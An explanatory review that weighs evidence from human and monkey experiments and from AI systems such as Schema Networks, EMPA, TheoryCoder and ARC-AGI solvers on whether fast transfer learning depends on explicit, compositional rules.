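People couldn't have considered half a million possibilities in the time they took to respond. Three-quarters of responses came within 30 seconds, so someone who needs half a second to a second per idea could try at most 30 to 60 ideas. When Rule and colleagues cut the search to 5,000 steps, Fleet's performance fell sharply, while MPL kept at least 84 percent of its learning rate. MPL stayed within the range of human performance with 50 steps, and even with 20.

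These results suggest that people combine general techniques for finding rules, but they aren't evidence that people keep a growing library of rules. MPL uses the same operations and techniques for every puzzle and doesn't save the rule from one puzzle for the next. Rule and colleagues also chose techniques that suit lists, and mostly chose puzzles where those techniques would be useful.

We may learn more about reuse from MPL's failures. It made no correct predictions for 12 of the rules, including finding the largest number in a list, adding up the numbers and reversing their order. People averaged well over 50 percent on those three. A likely reason is that people already know what a maximum or a total is and only have to recognise it, whereas MPL has to construct it from basic operations. If so, people were reusing knowledge they had gained long beforehand, which the experiment didn't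 measure.

### A video game without familiar objects

People's earlier knowledge also complicates the comparison between people and machines on Frostbite. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by preventing players from using it. The researchers designed a game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but didn't explain the goal.

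Dubey and colleagues then redrew the game in different ways while leaving its layout and goal unchanged. A new group of 120 people played each version:

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
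| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hide among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Recognizing the objects helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 people did so. But a much more basic idea, that anything that stands out from its background is worth exploring, helped more. Hiding the blocks among decoys raised the average time from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes.

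The versions with disguised empty space involve a simple kind of rule reuse. A player who discovers that one patterned strip is a ladder can treat every strip with the same pattern as a ladder. When no two ladders looked alike, players had to find each one separately, and the average time rose from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes, which shows the benefit of applying a learned rule to new objects. None of the versions tested whether people build one rule into another.

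Visual complexity probably doesn't explain why people slowed down in the altered games. Dubey and colleagues tested this by having a learning program play similar versions of a smaller game. The program began with no knowledge of keys or ladders and needed about four million moves to finish, compared with about 3,000 for people. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program, but making similar objects look different nearly doubled its moves. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which treats things that look alike in the same way.

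The 20-minute average for the hardest version is less exact than the others. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Still, the difference is large enough to show that general visual knowledge explains much of how quickly people learn such games. Knowledge of gravity and of the controls mattered less, since turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the average time only to about three minutes.

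### Instructions and other players

Players can also get knowledge from other people. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, studied this in Frostbite with far more people than the two authors who had timed themselves for the 2016 paper. Without help, most players soon passed the score that an improved version of the DQN reached after 115 hours of practice. Tsividis and colleagues then compared four groups on their first attempt at the game:

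| Group | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 |
| Birds, fish and other animals blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watched another player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Players who had watched a video or read the manual scored around 1,000 on their first attempt, while players without help needed about five minutes to reach that score.

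Blurring the animals in Frostbite had no significant effect, while replacing objects with plain blocks in Dubey and colleagues' game more than doubled the playing time. These results are compatible. Players of the blurred Frostbite could still see the ice floes, water and igloo clearly, and could tell that the blurred animals were separate objects. Knowing about birds also helps little in Frostbite, where a bird can push a person along. In the other game, players could tell from the key and the door what they had to do.

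Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) reported a smaller experiment in *Avoiding frostbite*, a commentary on Lake and colleagues' article. Twenty people played for five minutes, and half first read a short description of how the game works. Those who read it scored 2,440 on average, and the others 1,333. The best player with instructions reached 7,720 points after two minutes, while the best without them reached 3,530 after about four. With ten people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the larger study.

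Tessler and colleagues argue that language is especially useful for knowledge that is abstract, hard to observe or dangerous to discover alone, such as which plants are poisonous. Language also lets each generation start from what the previous one learned. In their reply, Lake and colleagues add that a better understanding of the early building blocks of thought would make language learning easier to explain.

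Tsividis and colleagues take the manual's success as a hint that players build a mental model of the game, since a reader can't just copy moves as someone watching a video might. That is plausible, but the manual also stated the goal, which would help almost any learner. In rule-learning terms, a manual supplies finished rules, so players don't have to search for them, but they still have to combine them with what is happening on the screen.

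These experiments used different tasks and measured different things, so we can't calculate exactly how much each factor contributes to how fast people learn. In the game studies, most of that speed seems to come from general knowledge about objects and, where it was available, help from other people. But those studies don't isolate the effect of recombining rules. The egg experiments come closest to isolating it, and in them a helpful order roughly doubled the accuracy of people's predictions.

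### Theories or case law?

When people reuse what they know, the pieces they reuse may not be much like rules. In *Theories or fragments?*, another commentary on the article, Chater and Oaksford (2017) accepted that human-like intelligence needs flexible, compositional representations. But they rejected the idea that people organise their knowledge into intuitive theories of physics or psychology, because they considered that knowledge too sparse and contradictory.

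They cite research on the "illusion of explanatory depth" as evidence of sparseness. Most people feel they understand how a fridge stays cold or how a crossbow works, but can offer only a few sketchy pieces of an explanation when asked. A handful of axioms can determine a large part of physics or decision theory, but people's intuitions about heat or probability contradict each other. Some of those intuitions support the axioms and others conflict with them.

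Chater and Oaksford compare knowledge to case law. A judge decides a new case by linking it to earlier ones, and the decision becomes a precedent for later cases. The result is a "loosely inter-linked history of reusable fragments", consistent in places but not as a whole. They argue that speakers likewise handle each new sentence by extending examples they have met before, and that no complete grammar generates all the sentences.

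Lake and colleagues replied that even a shallow understanding of a fridge may be best described as an incomplete causal model. They also argued that reasoning from past cases needs structure. A judge chooses a precedent because the offence and circumstances are similar, not because the plaintiffs have the same surname. Likewise, people see two handwritten letters as similar because similar strokes produced them, even if few of their pixels match. Someone reasoning from stored examples would therefore still need some representation of causes to determine which examples are relevant.

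Lake and colleagues conceded that people may put together some small theories on the spot, so it would not be surprising if these were vague and conflicted with one another. They argued that people's early understanding of objects and other people is the most coherent, but still much cruder than a scientific theory. For instance, a mental model of falling blocks might use simplified shapes and make only rough predictions.

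Both sides therefore accept that people reuse parts of what they know, but they disagree about whether those parts form coherent rules. A learner with one coherent rule for falling objects should change all its predictions about them when it corrects that rule. But a learner with separate fragments might know that a hammer and a feather fall together on the Moon, yet still expect a heavy ball to land before a light one in another vacuum.

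The experiments partly support each side. In the egg task, people who had begun with an elaborate guess often patched it when new examples arrived, much as a court stretches an old precedent. Others found a short formula and applied it correctly to combinations they had never seen. A simple model based on similarity to earlier examples couldn't reproduce their predictions, but Chater and Oaksford have a far more flexible kind of generalisation in mind, so the model's failure doesn't refute them.

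Familiar fragments can also mislead people. When Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a game with a robot and a princess, the players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Shared parts in the brain

The review *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which people receive instructions that combine familiar stimuli, rules and responses in new ways. People can respond correctly on the first trial of a new combination. Researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to recognise patterns, to identify the parts of a task from brain scans. It could identify the same parts in new tasks from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling behaviour. This is more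 direct evidence of recombination than the game studies, although the participants received the rules in words and didn't have to discover them.

Monkeys reuse parts too. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, published in *Nature*, trained two monkeys on three tasks. A coloured shape appeared, and the monkey answered by looking towards one of four targets:

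| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Shape task | Whether the shape was more like a rabbit or a T | Upper left or lower right |
| First colour task | Whether the colour was closer to red or green | Upper right or lower left |
| Second colour task | Whether the colour was closer to red or green | Upper left or lower right |

The second colour task combines the judgement from the first colour task with the eye movements from the shape task. The researchers switched tasks after a block of trials without telling the monkeys which task came next. They recorded from neurons in five brain areas.

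The activity of 480 recorded neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex at any moment can be written as a list of 480 numbers, or a point in a space with 480 dimensions. A subspace is a smaller set of directions within that space. If activity moves one way along a direction when the monkey sees red and the other way when it sees green, that direction represents colour. Tafazoli and colleagues trained a classifier to find this direction during one colour task and then tested it on the other. This worked whichever of the two tasks they trained it on, even though the tasks required different eye movements. A classifier for the eye movements also worked across the two tasks that used the same targets.

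The colour signal appeared before the eye-movement signal. On individual trials, it predicted the eye-movement signal, but only for the pair of targets that the current task used. The same colour signal therefore led to different movements in different tasks, much as different rules can use the same predicate. In this way, it also resembles a neural module whose output keeps its meaning across tasks. In three of the other four brain areas, the colour signal carried over less well between tasks, and in the fourth it didn't carry over significantly.

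Task order also affected how quickly the monkeys regained their accuracy on the second colour task. Over the first 20 trials, they were about ten percentage points more accurate if that was the last task they had done with the same pair of targets than if the shape task had come in between.

These results make it hard to treat reusing parts of tasks as distinctively human. They also show that a brain can share parts between tasks without anything that looks like a written rule, although patterns of neural activity might still carry out a rule. An important limit of the study is that the monkeys had already learned all three tasks, so they were working out which one applied rather than learning a new one. The recordings don't show that knowing two of the tasks made the third easier to learn.

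*Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* goes further in testing new tasks. Macaques drew images that were often new to them, with no moving cue to follow. The images were too varied for the animals to memorise a solution for each, so they had good reason to learn reusable movements, called action symbols. Many images could be broken down in more than one way, and an animal's choice revealed what it had learned before. The task is close to the one that BPL solves with its library of pen strokes. But reusing a stroke is much simpler than using a rule for "parent" inside a rule for "grandparent", and neither monkey study tested anything like that.

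### What behaviour can reveal about stored knowledge

The egg experiments count against any theory in which people learn the same rule regardless of the order of the examples. Response times in the list experiment make it unlikely that people search through hundreds of thousands of candidates. Results like these constrain what a learner carries forward and how much it can search, but they don't determine the form in which it stores its knowledge.

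An order effect doesn't require a library of rules. The order of training also affects neural networks, as catastrophic forgetting shows. On Lake and Baroni's nonsense-word task, a model with explicit rules and a network without them predicted people's answers about equally well.

Many participants in the egg experiments stated the correct formula in plain words. But Zhao and colleagues had asked them for a rule, and people can put a rule into words after finding the answer in some other way. Chater and Oaksford point out that people's explanations of their own behaviour often appear to be made up for the occasion. A stated rule is better evidence of how someone found the answer if it also predicts their later answers, including the mistakes.

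A more revealing test would change one part of what someone has learned. Suppose a person who knows the full egg rule is told that stripes now add segments instead of multiplying them. If the person's rule refers to a separate idea of what stripes do, they should immediately make correct predictions for eggs with both stripes and spots, just as correcting the rule for "parent" also corrects "grandparent". Someone who learned only a habit for each kind of egg would need new examples. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. Success would show that parts of the person's knowledge can change separately, but not whether those parts are symbols or patterns of activity like those in the monkeys' brains.

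## Is explicit composition needed for fast transfer?

Unlike psychologists, engineers know what they built into the learners they study, so they can give the same new game to a machine with explicit rules and to one without, and compare how quickly they learn. For several years, the machines with explicit rules learned much faster. By late 2026, general language models could match people on games designed to test how quickly a player learns, although at least one of these models wrote its own rules as it played.

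### One set of rules for many versions of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a system on one version of the game and tested it on others. The system receives the screen as a list of entities, such as parts of the paddle and the bricks, each with a position and other attributes. From these it learns schemas, which are small rules of cause and effect. A schema predicts that an entity will have some attribute, or that a reward will arrive, if certain conditions hold now. Written as logic rules, two simplified schemas might be:

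```
paddle_at(Q,next) :- paddle_at(P,now), left_of(Q,P), press(left).
reward(next)      :- ball_at(P,now), brick_at(Q,now), touching(P,Q).
```

A schema predicts its effect when all its conditions hold, and one such schema is enough, just as being either a mother or a father is enough to be a parent. P and Q can stand for any positions, so the same schemas cover the whole screen.

The system learns the schemas for each attribute one at a time:

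1. It looks for conditions that predict some of the attribute's appearances without a single false alarm.
2. It drops any conditions that the schema doesn't need.
3. It sets aside the cases that the schema explains and searches for another schema to explain the rest, up to a fixed number.

To play, the system searches ahead for the earliest reward that seems reachable, then works backwards through the schemas to find moves that lead to it.

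Kansky and colleagues trained it on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout. For comparison, they trained A3C, a neural network that learns by trial and error, on 200,000 frames of the standard version. Neither had any practice on the altered versions:

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
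| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in a random place | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The middle column matters most because Schema Networks were given information about the entities on the screen, which an ordinary network doesn't get. Giving A3C this information helped on two of the versions, but it still did much worse than Schema Networks. Kansky and colleagues also tried Progressive Networks, which freeze a trained network and connect a new one to it. These needed a lot more training on the version with the wall, while Schema Networks already had every schema they needed.

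In another test, bricks of six colours were worth one point and bricks of two colours were worth minus one. The colours were mixed at random during training, but in the test the two kinds of brick were on opposite halves of the wall. Schema Networks averaged 5.8 points and A3C with entities averaged 1.6, which suggests that only Schema Networks had isolated the effect of a brick's colour.

The ball, paddle and bricks followed the same laws in every version, so the system applied old rules to new layouts and never had to build one rule into another. It also needed the entities identified for it and couldn't handle chance events. The researchers removed contradictory observations from the data before training.

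### EMPA and 300 people

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested a more ambitious system on 90 simple video games and compared it with 300 people. Every object was a plain block of one colour, and the colours changed from player to player. Players therefore couldn't recognise a key or a monster, which removed one of the advantages that Dubey and colleagues had measured.

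The system is called EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. For each game, it learns a description with three parts: how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. EMPA rates them by how well they explain what has happened so far:

```
P(description | observations) ∝ P(observations | description) × P(description)
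```

The sign "∝" means "is proportional to". EMPA gives every description the same starting probability, so only the observations can make one more probable than another. To get useful observations quickly, it plans to bring together types of object it hasn't yet seen touch. It then uses the most probable description as a simulator and searches for winning moves.

Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning like this:

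```
efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)
```

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins only two levels in the same number of steps scores 0.0008. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of them. An improved version of the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45.

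In one game, the player must push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. The DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and did not win the others within a million steps. In another game, where the player catches butterflies, the DQN won four levels fairly quickly but never won the fifth, because a small difference in the obstacles made its learned behavior fatal. EMPA could plan a new route with the rules it already had.

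Tsividis and colleagues say that the DQN isn't a serious rival, since it is still moving at random when most people have finished the game. Their experiments disabling parts of EMPA are more informative. When EMPA explored at random or lost some of its planning aids, it failed about as many games as the DQN. These weakened versions could still learn explicit rules, but rules alone weren't enough for fast learning.

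EMPA's other great advantage was that it described games in part of the Video Game Description Language, which the researchers had also used to write them. It considers 14 kinds of interaction, such as destroying, collecting and teleporting, which only contact can cause. It can combine these interactions to describe games it has never seen, but it couldn't learn about a magnet that pulls from a distance. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how well the approach would work where the world doesn't fit the language so closely.

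### Rules written by a language model

An ordinary programming language can describe the magnet, but it also allows far more wrong programs. Language models have made the search manageable because they can generate a plausible program from a few observations. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) presented a general way to do this, with a search procedure that uses test results to correct the code. WorldCoder, a system described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has a language model write Python code for what each action does and what reward it brings. The system can then plan by running the code, without calling the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that people can inspect such a program and check it separately from the model that wrote it.

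TheoryCoder, from *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), shows how the parts work together, for example in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

The system starts with a program that predicts that nothing ever changes:

```
def next_state(state, action):
    return state
```

Then it repeats this cycle:

1. It takes an action, such as moving right, and compares the result with the prediction. If the player has moved, the program was wrong.
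2. It collects these errors and sends them to a language model together with the current program.
3. The language model rewrites the program until the errors disappear or the budget runs out. An early version might cover only walking, and a later one might add walls and boxes.
4. One planner chooses a series of abstract steps, such as getting a box onto a marked square. Another runs the Python program to find the key presses for each step.

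On the next level, the system keeps the program and calls the language model only if a prediction fails. The same cycle works for Baba Is You, a puzzle where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Across these and other puzzles, TheoryCoder made up to 24.5 times fewer calls to a language model than methods that used the model alone, partly because it could reuse its program on similar levels.

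However, people wrote the abstract steps. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* acknowledges that writing them is tedious and that people disagree about which abstractions are right. A rule learner has the same difficulty with intermediate predicates. A follow-up, *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), aims to remove the need for hand-made abstractions.

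*PoE-World* (2025) describes a system that models a game by combining many small programs instead of writing one long program. It learned from brief demonstrations of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, then played both the originals and altered versions with familiar types of object in new arrangements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from collecting a key, which never happened in the demonstration. The system was the only one tested that got the key, and it did so in both the original and the altered version.

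These systems combine the two approaches in dispute, explicit rules and general networks. A general network trained on enormous amounts of human text and code proposes the rules, and an ordinary program then stores and applies them.

### Two hours of Atari

Networks without explicit rules have also come to learn much faster. The DQN did badly at Frostbite even after 924 hours of play, but EfficientZero (2021) and BBF (2023) reached roughly human performance, averaged over a standard set of 26 Atari games, after only about two hours of play per game. A network can therefore learn many such games in about the time the human professional had, without being given a language for describing them. An average can hide poor scores on particular games, so this result doesn't by itself show that the gap on Frostbite has closed.

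Frostbite was also a test of flexibility. BBF would have the same trouble with changed goals as the DQN because it too learns to estimate future score. EfficientZero also learns to predict the consequences of its moves, but it trains those predictions on the game's usual rewards, so a very different goal would probably need new training.

An explicit model has a clear advantage when the goal changes, at least in principle. Tsividis and colleagues point out that one could give EMPA's planner almost any goal, including losing as fast as possible, without changing its description of the game. They suggest this as an extension and didn't test it. Kansky and colleagues changed the layout of Breakout but not its goal.

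### Games without instructions

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them.

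Soon after the release of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, two leading language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer results from December:

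| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled. Much of the apparent inability to learn was therefore a failure to retain what the model had already worked out.

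ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules, and made up its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning. This is strong evidence that a general network can come to use explicit rules that nobody wrote for it, but it doesn't show that the network needs them. To test that, someone would have to stop the model from writing rules and measure how much worse it plays.

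The number of actions is also only one measure of efficiency. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, and the model had learned from a vast amount of text before its first game. GPT-6 Astra needed as little experience with each new game as people did, but the test doesn't compare how much experience each had beforehand.

### What the best puzzle solvers do

The ARC Prize competition limits computing power and bars internet access, so entrants can't use the largest models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest in 2026 with 91.25 percent, up from the winning score of 24.03 percent in 2025. Three other teams also passed 85 percent in 2026. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

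*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems in detail. It runs on an open language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples, and another component inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agent tries short series of actions to test its guesses about a game. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which it can still read when the earlier part of the game no longer fits in the model's input. The system doesn't train its weights on the test games.

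This is close to the library of rules that earlier AI research envisaged, although each library serves a single game. On the public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. But the written rules don't fully explain these results, which Frieder attributes to many choices together, including reinforcement learning and ways of fitting a large model onto modest hardware.

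Explicit programs without a strong network do much worse. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural solver of 2025, it reached 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard.

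Small networks without language-model pretraining don't do well either, though they have improved. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. It solved 44 percent of the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

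Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, measured more directly what explicit parts add. Their system first divides each grid into objects. A language model then suggests which of 22 fixed patterns, such as filling a hole or completing a symmetry, might explain the change. The system keeps the suggestions that recur across the examples and gives them as hints to a language model, which produces the answer. They tested it with and without the hints, and with and without a vote among several attempts:

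| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 15.0% |
| With voting | 17.5% |
| With hints | 20.5% |
| With hints and voting | 24.4% |

The hints added 5.5 points without voting and 6.9 points with it. Preparing them took extra computation, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Das and colleagues trace many of the remaining failures to puzzles that need several dependent steps or a pattern outside the 22.

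Their scores date from late 2025, and Frieder's agents have since scored more than three times as high on the same type of puzzle. A fixed set of hand-made parts helped a weaker model, but it wasn't the only way to get a high score, and it limited what the system could express. Frieder's agents still use explicit programs, but they write the programs themselves.

### When a new combination isn't new

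A system may score well on unseen puzzles because it can recombine familiar parts, or because the puzzles were less new than they looked. Capone (2026) examined this question in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, using 30 operations on coloured grids, including rotating the grid, sliding everything to one side and changing a colour. One network saw examples of a transformation and sent a message of eight initially meaningless symbols to a second network, which had to apply the transformation to a new grid without seeing the examples.

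The networks trained on every operation on its own, along with 639 pairs and 600 triples of operations. Capone held back another 212 pairs and 300 triples for testing, but only 6 of those pairs and 100 of those triples were transformations the networks had not seen in training.

There are two main reasons for this. First, some combinations are equivalent to a simpler operation. For example, turning a grid a quarter turn clockwise and then mirroring it from left to right is the same as swapping its rows and columns, which was already one of the 30 operations. Second, Capone had randomly rotated, reflected and recoloured the training examples, a common way to get more examples from a data set. If the training set contains "slide everything left, then outline the shapes", rotating that example a quarter turn clockwise produces an example of "slide everything up, then outline the shapes".

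Capone therefore based the results on the 100 new triples. The networks got 19.1 percent of them exactly right when the second network's errors could directly adjust the first, and 15.8 percent when the first learned only from whether the second had succeeded. Copying the input would have scored zero, so the networks had learned to recombine operations to some extent. But their accuracy on single operations was as high as 72.3 percent, and they hardly transferred to real ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, succeeding on easy versions of 3 out of 80 held-back types and on none at the original difficulty.

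The networks that learned only from success reached 15.8 percent when they learned single operations first, then pairs, then triples, but only 2.3 percent when everything was mixed together from the start. In the mixed version, the first network came to send nearly the same message whatever examples it received. When Capone added a reward for messages that depended on the examples, the score rose to 15.0 percent without any special order. Here, at least, starting with easy tasks helped by preventing the first network from sending nearly the same message every time, not by supplying parts for the hard tasks.

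The messages also had no obvious grammar. The networks recombined what they had learned without stringing together names for the parts. The message for a pair of operations contained the usual message for one of its parts in only 2 to 4 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

This test used only familiar operations, in new combinations. ARC-AGI-1 is similar because, according to Vakde, its training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation. A learner that does well on either test may still be unable to form new concepts. The ARC Prize organisers are developing a fourth test, planned for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

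### A perfect score without reusable parts

Even when the combinations are new, a perfect score doesn't prove that a network has learned parts it could use elsewhere. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) designed an experiment to show this in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*. Each picture contained one object, which the network had to move left or up. Two kinds of shape, two colours and two moves made eight combinations, and the networks trained on four. The hardest test combination differed from every training combination in at least two of shape, colour and move.

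An ordinary network, an image network, a transformer and a network designed to find objects produced no correct pictures for that combination. The researchers' own network got every picture right. Its last layer copied pixels from the input to the output, so the researchers could see where each pixel had come from. The network was shifting whole rows and columns, including the background, and had not learned to pick out an object and move it.

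The researchers had designed the network to have this preference for whole rows and columns. When the task was to rotate the object instead, the preference didn't help, and the network failed on the hardest combination like all the other networks. A network with a separate representation of "object" could have reused it and learned only the new movement.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that tests of compositionality should examine a network's internal features as well as its score. They mainly examined the last layer, so earlier layers could still contain rule-like structure. But the network probably has no reusable idea of an object, because it failed on rotation.

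### Necessary, sufficient or convenient

The claim that fast transfer *needs* explicit rules is the easiest to refute, because one good counterexample would be enough. It would have to be a network that contains no rules, writes none down, and learns new tasks as quickly as a rule-based system with comparable earlier experience. EfficientZero and BBF come close in learning speed on Atari, but they learn each game from scratch, so they are evidence about fast learning, not transfer. GPT-6 Astra transfers what it knows to new games, but it wrote rules while doing so.

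It is harder to show that explicit composition is necessary. One network's failure doesn't mean that every network without explicit rules would fail, as progress since 2016 has shown several times. The evidence would be stronger if researchers tried many designs with plenty of varied training and found that only those with rules succeeded. Removing the rules from those designs would also have to ruin their transfer while leaving their old skills intact.

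Showing that rules are *sufficient* requires a system whose rules, rather than some other component, account for its fast learning. EMPA comes closest, but only in games that suit its rule language, with the objects already picked out and with good methods of exploring and planning. Rules are merely *convenient* if a system can reach the same result without them but needs more resources to do so. TheoryCoder makes fewer calls to a language model, which is evidence of convenience, as are the small gains from Das and colleagues' hints.

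The answer depends on what counts as an explicit rule. A Python function and a line of GPT-6 Astra's shorthand clearly do. A pattern of activity inside a network should count only if it passes a test like the one suggested for the magic eggs, since otherwise any successful network would qualify. Suppose an agent has learned a game in which a key opens a door, and its plans for a dozen levels depend on that fact. If researchers can alter one identifiable part of the network so that the agent expects to need two keys, and its plans for all the levels change accordingly while the rest of its play stays the same, then that part functions as a rule. It doesn't if they have to retrain the agent on each level.
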